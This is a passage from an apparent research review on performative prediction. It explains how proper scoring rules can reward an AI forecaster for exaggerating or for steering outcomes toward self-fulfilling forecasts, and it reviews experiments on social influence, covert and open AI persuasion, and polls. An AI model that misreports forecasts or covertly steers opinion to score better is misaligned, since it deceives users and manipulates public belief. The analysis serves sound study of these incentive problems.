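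These exaggerations are tiny because the outcome is nearly certain. With the gentler curve (coefficient 3), the only accurate forecast is about 0.64, with an expected loss of 0.23. If the AI announces certainty, the chance of a majority for T rises to 0.84 and the expected loss falls to 0.16. An AI that minimised its expected Brier loss would therefore tell philosophers that a majority for T was certain, overstating the chance by 16 percentage points. So the reward can favour an inaccurate forecast even when only one forecast would be accurate.

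The size of the exaggeration follows from setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero. At any best forecast strictly between 0 and 1,

p − R(p) = R′(p) × (p − ½)

where R′(p) is the slope of the response function. The error on the left is the slope times the distance of the forecast from an even chance. An honest forecast can therefore be the best one only if the curve is flat at that point, or if the forecast is exactly one half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is not peculiar to the Brier score. For every strictly proper rule, and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function that has no other fixed point and yet rewards some other forecast more. They also prove that if one draws a smooth response function at random, under mild conditions, the probability that any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both honest and optimal is zero.

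In their bank-run example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the response function makes forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% self-fulfilling. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, so the score favours neither, even though the bank will probably survive after the first and probably fail after the second. But an AI that is willing to exaggerate minimises its expected loss by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the chance of one to 94.6% and lowers the loss to 0.054.

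The logarithmic score limits exaggeration because a forecaster who announces certainty and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. An AI graded by this score would announce 0.991 with the steep curve, when the actual chance would be 0.987, and 0.89 with the gentle curve, when the actual chance would be 0.79.

Penalties for lying also help without solving the problem. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, imagines an expert whose forecast pulls the chance part of the way, α, from its baseline b towards the announced figure. The baseline here is the chance if nobody had announced anything. The expert also risks an audit, with an expected penalty of A/2 times the squared distance between the forecast and b. Under the Brier score, if the denominator below is positive, the expert's best announcement is

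b + α(2b − 1) / (2 − 4α + A)

unless this falls outside the range from 0 to 1, in which case it is the nearer end. With a baseline of 0.70, α = 0.25 and no audits, the expert announces 0.80 and the chance ends up at 0.725. With A = 2 the expert announces 0.73. Chan proves that no finite penalty makes the exact truth the best announcement, except when the baseline is 0, ½ or 1. The direction of the lie depends on how people react. If confident forecasts pull the chance back towards one half, as when a favourite's supporters stop bothering to vote, experts do better by understating their confidence.

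Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee and relying on the audit penalty alone. That could work for a human expert whose documents a court can demand, but Chan admits it is unclear how anyone would impose such a penalty on an algorithm. To recognise a misreport, an auditor would also already need to know roughly what the true chance was.

### How far a better scoring rule can help

Oesterheld and colleagues prove limits on how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. For a forecast of one event under the Brier score, the error is at most half the steepest slope of the response function. If the event's probability moves by a quarter of a point for every point the forecast moves, the forecast can be off by up to 12.5 percentage points. The corresponding limit for the logarithmic score is about 5.6 points.

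Their simulations suggest that these limits are not overly cautious. With straight-line response functions, the largest errors they found matched the limits for every slope up to one half. Above that, the errors shrank because the outcome followed the forecast so closely that even an exaggerated forecast nearly came true.

They also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated response functions and the quadratic score, a version of the Brier score. The straight-line distance between the announced and true probabilities averaged 0.10, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138. Sizeable errors were therefore common under simple assumptions, but these are toy functions, and the results are little evidence of how often a real forecaster would meet functions like them.

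For a yes-or-no event, a developer who knows a limit on the slope can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. The proof uses a rule whose stakes grow exponentially with the announced chance, so that the AI always loses more by misreporting than it gains by steering. This exponential growth makes the rule very hard to use. If the steepest slope is 2, as in the numerical example, guaranteeing an error below five percentage points by this method requires a penalty for a small misreport that is almost 800 times as large when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. For an error below one point, the ratio is about 300 trillion. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has exponentially growing stakes, and they warn that an AI trained with one might forecast badly wherever the stakes are low.

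The exponential rule also leaves the AI to choose between consensuses. It always gives the higher of two fixed points a better score, and its mirror image always gives the lower one a better score. So the developer gets near-honesty by fixing in advance which consensus the AI prefers.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function with a given limit on its slope. This matters for the survey of philosophers, which could find a majority for T, a majority against it, or neither. With three outcomes, a forecaster can misreport in one direction to push the result in another. If the misreport itself lowers its expected score only a little and the push makes the result more predictable, the forecaster can score better by misreporting. The unavoidable error in the proof is small, about 0.013 times the steepest slope when reactions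 are weak, so the theorem doesn't show that every scoring rule must perform badly.

### Optimal forecasts and stable forecasts

All these exaggerations come from a forecaster that accounts for its own influence. A forecast is performatively optimal if no alternative would score better once people had reacted to that alternative. It is performatively stable if no alternative would score better on the outcomes that the original forecast produces.

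Suppose the AI has announced 0.987 and the chance is now 0.987. This forecast is performatively stable, because no other number would score better if the chance stayed at 0.987. But it is not performatively optimal, because optimality also accounts for how an announcement changes the chance, and announcing 1 would change it and lower the loss.

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the performatively stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, where p = R(p). A forecast p is performatively stable when it is the best forecast for an event whose chance stays at R(p), and a strictly proper rule makes R(p) the only best forecast for that event. The forecast of 0.40 is therefore performatively stable, even though it is not a stable fixed point.

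Oesterheld and colleagues think an AI that seeks performative stability would probably be safer than one that seeks performative optimality. It would report what it believes and would not pick a fixed point to serve a goal. But it would still end up at a fixed point, and which one would depend on accidents such as where it started.

Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always be accurate in the sense of satisfying a form of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. He takes algorithms that stay calibrated even when an adversary picks each outcome after seeing the forecast, and turns them into forecasters for events that react to predictions. Unlike Grunberg and Modigliani's proof, his allows gaps in the response function. Where no single number is correct, the forecaster randomises among several.

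However, the method learns from repeated forecasts and outcomes, and the 2050 survey happens only once. The simplest guarantee is that forecasts and outcomes agree on average to within five percentage points, and by Perdomo's bound it takes about 25,000 rounds to reach this with 95% confidence. The bound assumes the worst case, and far fewer rounds might be enough in practice. A developer who ran many quick panels could use the method more easily than one who had to wait decades for each answer.

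He also proves that his calibrated forecasts are performatively stable under squared error, and then gives an example in which they are as inaccurate as possible. In it, the true chance is 0.01 above any forecast of 0.5 or less and 0.01 below any higher forecast. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster that switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst available, and its forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Announcing 0 or 1 instead would reduce the expected squared error to 0.01.

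Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes. This is reasonable when a prediction is meant to improve something, such as a patient's health, and the developer has said what counts as an improvement. It is much less convincing when the prediction is about opinion. In his example, predicting 0 and predicting 1 score equally well but produce opposite outcomes, so even a forecaster willing to steer can't use the score to choose between them.

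### Making forecasters compete

The developer could instead ask for conditional forecasts, which give the chance of an outcome under each possible action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) extends scoring rules to such forecasts by scoring the forecaster once both the action and the outcome are known. If the action is the announcement itself, the AI in effect reports the response function. It could tell the developer privately that announcing 0.035 would lead to a chance of 0.035 and that announcing 0.987 would lead to a chance of 0.987, and the developer would then choose which to announce.

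But the AI can influence which action the developer takes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker wants an outcome that has a 50% chance under one action and a 25% chance under another. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks the first action, and the forecaster has to predict an outcome with even odds, which is as hard to predict as possible. If the forecaster falsely reports that the first action gives only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the second, and the forecaster's expected loss under the logarithmic score falls from 0.69 to 0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always picks the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent a single forecaster from gaining by lying in this way.

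Hudson's solution is to use two or more forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the average score of the others. If one forecaster steers the decision-maker towards a predictable action, every forecaster's score rises equally, so the gain cancels out. Hudson proves that, under suitable decision rules, in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they truly prefer and all forecasters report honestly on that action. He also proves that only zero-sum scoring of this kind can achieve this while treating all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike. The main proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities.

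He tested the idea on small neural networks that predicted eight possible outcomes of eight possible actions. With ordinary training, the networks became more accurate about the actions the simulated decision-maker chose but less accurate about actions in general, because their predictions steered the choice towards actions that were easy to predict. This did not happen with zero-sum training, and the decision-maker got better results.

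For the forecast about philosophers, this would help a developer who wanted reliable advice about the effects of each announcement. It would not determine which announcement to make, because Hudson's method assumes the decision-maker already has preferences over the outcomes. The method works only if the conditional forecasts stay private until the developer has chosen. If philosophers read that either of two opposite announcements would come true, that would itself be a public forecast, and they might react to it in a third way.

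Hudson's theorems don't cover competition between *public* forecasts. Suppose two AI systems each publish a chance that T will win, philosophers react to the average of the two, and each system's score is its rival's Brier loss minus its own. The part of the loss due to uncertainty, q(1 − q), is the same for both and cancels, so neither system gains by making the future more predictable. But a system can still gain by moving the outcome closer to its own forecast than to its rival's. If both announce 0.035, one of them can switch to 0.90. The average becomes 0.47, the chance that T wins rises to 0.53, and the system that switched is now closer to the truth than its honest rival. When both announce 0.987, neither can gain by switching, and this is the game's only equilibrium. Competition removes the exaggeration, since both systems announce 0.987 rather than 1, but it also determines which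 consensus forms.

### How training can choose without anyone intending it

The training method can determine which consensus the AI favours even if the developer never considers which one it should favour. Suppose the developer runs many quick panels of philosophers, the steep response function applies each time, and the AI's first forecast is 0.43.

One method is repeated retraining, which treats the latest results as fixed facts. A forecast that starts at 0.43, above the boundary at 0.40, climbs to 0.987. Another method is to reward the AI for the accuracy it actually achieves and let it adjust its forecast in small steps that increase its reward. Near 0.43, lowering the forecast reduces the expected loss because it makes T's defeat more predictable. The AI therefore ends up announcing 0, and the chance of a majority falls to 0.027. Both methods reward accuracy and start from the same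 forecast with the same philosophers, but they lead to opposite consensuses.

Under this second kind of training, the boundary is at about 0.47, so the two methods give different results for any starting forecast between 0.40 and 0.47. An AI that experimented widely, instead of taking small steps, would find that announcing 1 scores even better.

With the gentle curve, retraining would reach the same forecast from any starting point. When reactions are stronger, it may never settle. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), this can happen as soon as the feedback reaches the limit in the theorem by Perdomo and colleagues. But retraining always settles on some forecast if the response function rises everywhere, as the philosophers' does. If they instead moved strongly enough against the forecast, retraining could alternate forever between a high forecast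 and a low one.

A developer who retrains in the first way can still bring back the incentive to steer by trying many learning algorithms and keeping the one with the best total score. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this search will favour algorithms that exploit their own influence. Hudson adds that economic competition might have the same effect, because customers who buy the forecasts with the best record would favour systems that happened to make their forecasts come true, even if no developer had trained them to do so.

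Training the AI only on past data does not determine what it will do once people read its forecasts, though this looks like the safest way to train it. The AI might ignore its readers and announce what would have happened without its forecast, which is 0.035 if philosophers start with an expectation of 0.30. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that it might notice that its forecast affects the outcome and look for a forecast consistent with those effects, which would lead to some fixed point. Hudson suggests that it might carry over a general habit of choosing whatever scores best, and begin to steer the outcome. All three behaviors would fit the training data equally well.

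These last suggestions are conjectures about trained systems. The theorems concern idealised forecasters that maximise a given score, or learning procedures that follow a given formula, and nobody has proved that a large language model trained to forecast will become either. Hudson's experiment shows that networks learn to steer when their training rewards it directly. His training procedure calculated how each prediction would change the decision-maker's choice and adjusted the networks accordingly, so the experiment doesn't show whether networks would learn to steer without that direct reward. A developer who trains a language model on old text and then rewards it for accuracy on live questions combines two of the methods above, and none of the theorems establishes which behaviour the model would learn.

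## Experiments on predictions and displayed opinion

Experiments on people other than philosophers give some idea of how strongly philosophers might react to a forecast of opinion. But an experiment can show that people follow a forecast without showing that two opposite forecasts would each come true. On the gentle curve from the numerical example, raising the announced chance of a majority for T from 20% to 80% raises the resulting chance from 32% to 74%. Despite this large influence, only one forecast on that curve would come true.

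In a stricter test, an experimenter takes groups that start out alike and tells some that the chance is 20% and others that it is 80%. Suppose the chance turns out to be 20% or lower after the low forecast and 80% or higher after the high one. A response function with no gaps must then meet the diagonal at least once in each of those ranges, so at least two forecasts would come true. The steep curve passes this test, with results of 12% and 94%. The gentle curve fails because people move towards each forecast without reaching it.

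None of the studies reviewed here showed people an AI's forecast of what their community would come to believe. Most showed people what earlier participants had chosen. In others, an AI argued for a position, or the researchers told participants that an AI had predicted their choice.

### Songs in parallel worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports the best-known experiment with parallel groups. Its 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so the worlds could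 differ only through chance and through people following one another.

A song's share of downloads varied more between two worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no download counts. The variation was greater in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Even so, the songs that people liked best when choosing independently never did very badly, and the least liked never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

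In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the displayed popularity of songs, so that the least popular appeared to later participants to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs regained their popularity. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because the songs at the top were worse.

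Both experiments show more than that people were influenced, since similar people who heard the same songs produced different charts. It is less clear whether the differences would have lasted. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) points out that a false lead survives only if the share of later people who choose the leading option is at least as large as its current share. Suppose only 15% of people prefer option A, but 95% of the first group happen to pick it. If an equally large second group goes halfway between its own taste and the crowd's, 55% choose A. A's overall share falls to 75%, so only 45% of the next group choose it, and the lead eventually disappears even though everybody has been influenced.

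Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier studies and found this pattern in every one. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another. When everyone before them had given the same wrong answer, they gave it too 37% of the time, which is striking but far from total conformity. The figure fell to 9% when a single person gave the right answer. In both song experiments, the songs' popularity was still moving back towards their appeal when the researchers stopped.

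He then ran an experiment long enough to see the final outcome. Participants made seven choices, mostly matters of taste, such as which of two paintings they preferred. In one version, he gave the less appealing option a false head start of about 110 choices to 10, and 3,500 people then chose in turn. The more appealing option still won all seven contests. This suggests that a forecaster who announced the wrong winner would influence people for a while but eventually be wrong.

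### Which party comes to own an issue

Political opinions can behave differently. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, recruited 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans for two experiments on 20 issues, such as whether to ban cryptocurrencies, that were too unfamiliar for either party to have a settled position. In eight worlds, participants could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with a statement, and each answer updated this information for the next person. In two other worlds, participants answered without it.

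In the first experiment, a plain survey of 2,271 people, Democrats and Republicans disagreed two to three times as much when participants could see the party positions. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. For instance, Democrats favoured a statement about genetic information and Republicans opposed it in two worlds, but they took the opposite sides in two others. Someone who saw only one of these worlds might well have attributed the split to the parties' values.

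Early answers strongly influenced later ones. The party difference among the first ten people to answer correlated at 0.67 with the difference among everyone who followed. Macy and colleagues also looked for the self-correction that van de Rijt had reported, by comparing the first, middle and last thirds of the participants, and found no sign that the worlds were converging. They suggest that this is because of what participants were shown. When people see download counts, the visible lead shrinks a little whenever someone goes against the trend. Participants here saw only which party was ahead, so a lead of one point looked the same as a lead of thirty.

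This is the best evidence here that one population can settle on different opinions depending on what it first hears. However, it concerns differences between parties, and the parties can swap sides without changing the overall majority. Between pairs of worlds, the majority view reversed within one party in 40% of cases and within both parties in 20%. Each world had only about 230 participants, who answered once and never argued with each other.

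In the second experiment, the participants themselves made forecasts. Another 2,310 people saw the same information about earlier answers. Before giving their own opinion, they had to pick an explanation for their party's position and then predict which party would be more likely to agree, with a chance of winning $100. The researchers expected this to strengthen social influence, but it weakened it. Participants who could see the trend predicted against it 38% of the time, and then tended to adopt the position they had predicted. In this experiment, party positions in the worlds without influence predicted the outcome better than the first ten people's answers did.

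Macy and colleagues think that explaining a party's position drew attention to what the statement meant and away from who supported it. If that is right, a forecast should influence philosophers less when they work through the arguments for T before hearing the forecast. But the second experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it which of them mattered.

### How a narrow lead can last

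Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, offer an explanation for why the song and party experiments seem to conflict. They used experimental data to estimate curves that give the probability of choosing an option for each share of earlier people who chose it. These curves work like the response function, and Herbert Simon used the same kind in his work on election forecasts. For each question, the researchers checked whether the less appealing option, the one people chose less often when they chose independently, ended up ahead in any world.

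| Experiment | Participants in the longest worlds | Questions | Questions where the less appealing option ended ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly matters of taste (van de Rijt) | 3,500 | 7 | 0 |
| Party positions (Macy and colleagues) | about 230 | 20 | 19 |
| Visual puzzles, art history and geometry | 100 | 30 | 13 |

In the party experiment, "option" means the party less inclined to agree with a statement, and a lead of any size counts, which is why the figure is higher than 13.

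The explanation depends on two quantities. The first, d, is the difference in appeal: how much more often people choose the better option when both are equally popular. The other, M, is the jump in an option's chances when it goes from just behind to just ahead. Immediately after the worse option takes the lead, the next person chooses it with probability

½ + (M − d)/2

This is above one half exactly when M is larger than d, and then a narrow lead can sustain itself. The worse option ended ahead in at least one world for 28 of the 29 questions where M was larger than d, but for only 5 of the other 26.

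The fit is impressive, but the researchers mostly checked the curves against the same data they used to estimate them, and their tests on separate data give more moderate support. Some of the shorter trials might also have corrected themselves if they had run longer. The taste experiment had the weakest effects and by far the longest worlds, so the table alone can't separate the influence of time from that of subject matter.

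A jump at the halfway mark can make several of the AI's forecasts come true without a large overall reaction. Suppose 45% of philosophers would accept T if they thought the contest was level, 55% if they heard that T would probably win a majority, and 35% if they heard that it probably would not, regardless of the exact number announced. Suppose also that other events could move the 2050 survey by a standard deviation of 10 points. Any forecast below one half then gives T a 7% chance of a majority, and any forecast above one half gives it a 69% chance. Forecasts of 7% and 69% would therefore both come true, with a reaction of only 20 points. In the earlier calculation, where the reaction grew evenly with the announced number, the same uncertainty required a reaction of more than 25 points.

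These figures are as hypothetical as the steep curve, but they suggest that an AI announcing "T will probably win" could have a different effect from one announcing "52%", because the verbal forecast tells readers only which side of one half the figure is on. However, Gelastopoulos and colleagues looked at experiments that displayed exact counts and still found some jump in people's responses at the halfway mark.

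The jump was largest for geometry questions, which require expertise most participants lacked, and smaller for visual puzzles and matters of taste. Philosophers who specialise in time are presumably like people judging paintings, who already have a view and trust it. Philosophers in other fields, who would also answer the survey, may be more like the people guessing at geometry.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues let groups settle on a shared name for a picture, then added committed members who always used a different name. Once the committed members made up about a quarter of the group, they could overturn the convention. But participants earned money by matching one another, which gave them a reason to switch regardless of which name was better. Philosophers have weaker reasons of this kind, such as wanting to work on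 the same topics as their colleagues.

### When people think an AI has predicted them

The experiments above displayed past choices. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested what happens when people believe an AI has made a prediction about them. They used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. Box A holds $1, and Box B holds either $3 or nothing. The participant may take both boxes or only Box B. An AI has supposedly already predicted the choice, and Box B holds the $3 only if the AI predicted that the participant would take Box B alone. The participant doesn't know the prediction and can't change what is in the box.

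Taking both boxes therefore always pays $1 more. Yet in the first study, 41% of participants took only Box B when told that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when told that a random wheel had filled the box. In a larger second study, the share was 42% to 45% with an AI and 15% with a random device. Across the two studies, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39 (95% interval 2.45 to 4.70). The researchers ran four studies with 1,305 people in total, and none involved a real prediction.

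One can defend taking only Box B by treating one's own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability q, people who take only Box B can expect 3q dollars, and people who take both can expect 1 + 3(1 − q). By this reasoning, taking one box is better if q is above two thirds. But participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at only about 62% on average, which is too low to justify taking one box. Those who took one box gave much the same figure as those who took both. Ignorance of AI doesn't seem to explain the choice either, since people who scored higher on a measure of AI literacy were more likely to take one box.

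Predictions by human experts can also have this effect. In a third study, 303 people read about three everyday versions of the problem, such as one in which a company has already decided whether to hire someone by predicting whether they would interview elsewhere. They gave up the sure benefit in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with a prediction by an AI and 36.6% with one by a human expert. A respected philosopher's forecast about T might therefore influence each reader at least as much as the AI's, although it would probably have fewer readers.

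The last study comes closest to testing whether different predictions lead to different outcomes. The researchers gave 201 people five rounds of the task and showed them after each round what the AI had predicted. The AI always predicted that half of the participants would choose one box and that the rest would choose two. The two groups' choices diverged, and the overall accuracy of the predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the AI never changed them. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, and note that an observer might conclude that the AI was good at predicting people.

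The payoffs could explain this result more simply. When the AI always predicted two boxes, Box B was always empty. Anyone who took it alone got nothing and could see that taking both would have paid $1. People in this group increasingly took both boxes, but they might have done the same if a machine that made no predictions had kept leaving Box B empty. When the AI always predicted one box, the share who took one box stayed about the same, so repeating that prediction did not make it more accurate. Separating the two explanations would require a control group with the same sequence of payoffs and no mention of prediction. The first three studies are good evidence that a supposed prediction influences choices, but the fourth is weak evidence that either of two predictions would have come true.

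The task also differs from the philosophers' case because participants reacted to a hidden prediction about their own choice, while philosophers would read an open forecast of everyone's opinion.

Forecasts about a whole situation can also influence people. In *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* (Petropoulos Petalas, van Schie and Hendriks Vettehen, 2017), 40 people played 180 rounds of a game in which they chose how much risk to take while inflating a balloon for money. Messages that the odds might soon improve or worsen changed how much risk they took and how much they earned, and the effect lasted even though the odds never changed. The players could not alter the odds, so the study shows only that forecasts can influence behaviour.

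The closest work on announcing where a community is heading is research on dynamic norms. Sparkman and Walton found that telling people that others are changing their behaviour can lead them to change their own, even when most people have not yet changed. A forecast that philosophers will accept T is a similar message, and could lead more of them to accept T while its supporters are still a minority. But these experiments concern habits such as sustainable consumption, which people can adopt without deciding whether a disputed claim is true.

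### What an AI can do by arguing

Trials in which an AI openly tries to change minds have found large effects. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with world championship debaters, professional canvassers and other skilled persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts had chosen their issues and researched them in advance. The AI systems also raised nearly three times as much money for charity as the canvassers did.

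The AIs' advantage seems to come from presenting a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. The results are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a bare forecast, which is one number with no arguments. An AI that also explained why it expected philosophers to accept T would be much closer to what Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

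AI systems can have far smaller effects on opinion in everyday use than in experiments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a working chatbot and recruited 3,160 people who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

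Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader scale of three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

Part of the difference arose because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Even when the researchers adjusted for this, the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was only 0.068 standard deviations. Brief remarks in a conversation about something else apparently persuade people much less than a sustained discussion does. Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

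A forecast of consensus has something in common with each kind of persuasion. A user who asks what philosophers will think of T has raised the subject, so the AI doesn't have to wait for an opening, but its reply may be as short as one of the chatbot's passing remarks. Velez and colleagues do not establish whether the length of the reply matters more than who raises the subject. In a side experiment, they paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. If a forecast's effect faded at anything like this rate, it would last until a survey in 2050 only if the forecast were constantly repeated or changed what people say to each other.

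A single AI can also push similar people in opposite directions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI was instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and it substantially raised or lowered belief accordingly. Arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive. So the forecaster's influence need not depend on being right about T.

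It is still not evidence of two lasting outcomes. Later corrections reversed the effect of the arguments for conspiracy theories, which suggests that participants had not settled into a new stable view. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. An honest AI might similarly be better at arguing for one side of the dispute about T than the other, although both sides of a philosophical dispute can often cite plenty of accurate information.

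All these persuasion trials measured how individuals changed after talking to an AI, but the participants did not then debate the issue with each other. Whether several forecasts could each come true may depend on that debate. A small effect on individuals in a trial can therefore accompany a large effect on a community, while a large individual effect can disappear once people discuss the issue.

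### Testing a forecast of opinion directly

Researchers might test opposite forecasts on whole communities by recruiting separate discussion groups, showing each an AI's forecast of how its members will vote on an unfamiliar question in a month, and letting them argue until then. Some groups would see no forecast. The researchers would estimate the response function from the share of groups that reached a majority after each forecast.

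Such an experiment would need many groups, because each one produces only one result. With 50 groups per forecast, a result of 94% would have a standard error of about 3 points, which is small enough to tell the steep curve from the gentle one after a forecast of 80%. Researchers would also have to follow the groups after the vote, since van de Rijt's results show that a trial can easily end before the correction is complete.

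The researchers would also need honest forecasts that disagree. A single AI cannot honestly forecast both a 20% and an 80% chance of a majority, unless it expects announcing each forecast to make that forecast accurate. The researchers could avoid this problem by using several AI systems that disagree and choosing at random which system's forecast each group sees.

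## What polls, markets and central banks show

Outside the laboratory, forecasts usually arrive together with news that could itself affect the outcome. If a poll puts a party ahead and the party then wins by more than expected, the poll may have attracted voters, or whatever put the party ahead may have kept winning it votes. To isolate the forecast's effect, researchers need something that changed the forecast, or people's knowledge of it, without changing the news. A random draw, a reform of voting days or a forecaster's mistake can do this.

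### Polls on policy

Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a referendum. Later they told participants what share of the public supported each policy, choosing the figure at random between 20% and 80%, and asked again. Raising the stated support from 20% to 80% raised participants' own support by about 8 points.

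This is a weak bandwagon effect. Each extra point of stated support added about 0.14 points of real support, far below the full point needed for two different poll results to each come true. At that rate, a poll that overstated support by 10 points would raise real support by 1.4 points. If the next poll were accurate, only about 0.2 points of that increase would remain after it.

The effect varied widely between issues and people. It was 13.5 points for free trade agreements, 6.3 for withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and 3.5 for public financing of elections, and only the first was statistically significant. Free trade divided the parties least, and people were least sure what the public thought of it. The estimates also imply an effect of about 19 points on someone who was evenly torn and almost none on someone who was certain of their own view.

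*Do Polls Influence Opinions?* (Arnesen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2017) tested whether errors in polls are self-reinforcing. The researchers asked members of a Norwegian survey panel whether the country should accept more Syrian refugees and whether measles vaccination should be compulsory. The first poll they showed came from only 10 to 15 answers, so it was likely to be far from accurate. It put support at 40% for more refugees and 93% for compulsory vaccination. Each later group saw the previous group's result, while control groups saw no results.

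If early errors had grown, the groups that saw polls would have drifted away from the controls, but they did not differ significantly on either question. With a few hundred people in each round, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Rothschild and Malhotra found, but it was less likely to miss a feedback loop strong enough to move opinion a long way. People who saw a poll were, however, about a quarter less likely to choose the neutral answer. A forecast about T might similarly lead undecided philosophers to take a side without pushing them towards either one in particular.

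### Forecasts that keep voters at home

An election forecast can make itself less accurate. If the favourite's supporters think the race is already won and stay at home, the favourite does worse than predicted. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) studied this with a game in which 1,171 people joined one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote. They won $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before each round, they saw a randomly chosen probability that their team would win. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when that probability was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away.

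The researchers found no sign that favourites and underdogs in the game reacted differently to such forecasts. If both sides stay at home in equal proportion, the favourite still wins, so the game does not show that these forecasts defeat themselves.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to the AI's forecast about T. They told some people that a candidate in a hypothetical Senate race was projected to get 55% of the vote, and told others that the candidate in the same race had an 87% chance of winning. The first group expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, and the second expected 64.6%. An AI that announced an 87% chance of a majority for T could likewise lead readers to overestimate how many philosophers will accept it.

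The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) reviewed the argument that followed in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout?*. Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen had also found that probabilities make people overestimate a candidate's lead, but they found no significant effect on intentions to vote (854 people, p = 0.13). The team behind the game replied that 93% of the people in that survey said they would vote, which left little room for an effect to appear. Gelman thought the null result was too noisy to settle the question and did not know whether such forecasts could swing an election. One of his readers commented that if forecasters had to allow for their own influence, "there would be multiple valid forecasts".

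Real elections provide stronger evidence on turnout. Until 2005, voters in France's western overseas territories could hear the mainland exit polls before they voted. A reform then moved their vote to the day before the mainland's. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compares these territories with the eastern ones, where voters never had this information. Between the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the west and from 55% to 64% in the east. The paper estimates that knowing the result had lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. It finds no significant effect in parliamentary elections, where the mainland result does not decide who represents a territory.

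They also found that voters in the western territories had leaned towards the mainland's winner when they knew who it was. The evidence for this is much thinner, consisting of 60 observations, and the estimate for the period after the reform comes from only four rounds of voting. That estimate implies that each extra point of a candidate's lead on the mainland went with a four-point *worse* margin in the west, which is hard to believe as a general pattern. The data also can't show whether people switched candidates or the loser's supporters stayed at home. Either way, the fall in turnout didn't obviously help the trailing candidate.

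Two other studies found smaller or more local effects on turnout. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimates that turnout in the second round of the presidential election fell by 3 to 4 points after Belgian and Swiss media released exit polls while people were still voting. Alabrese and Fetzer (2024) found that British national polls predicting a one-sided election reduce turnout, especially in constituencies that people already consider safe.

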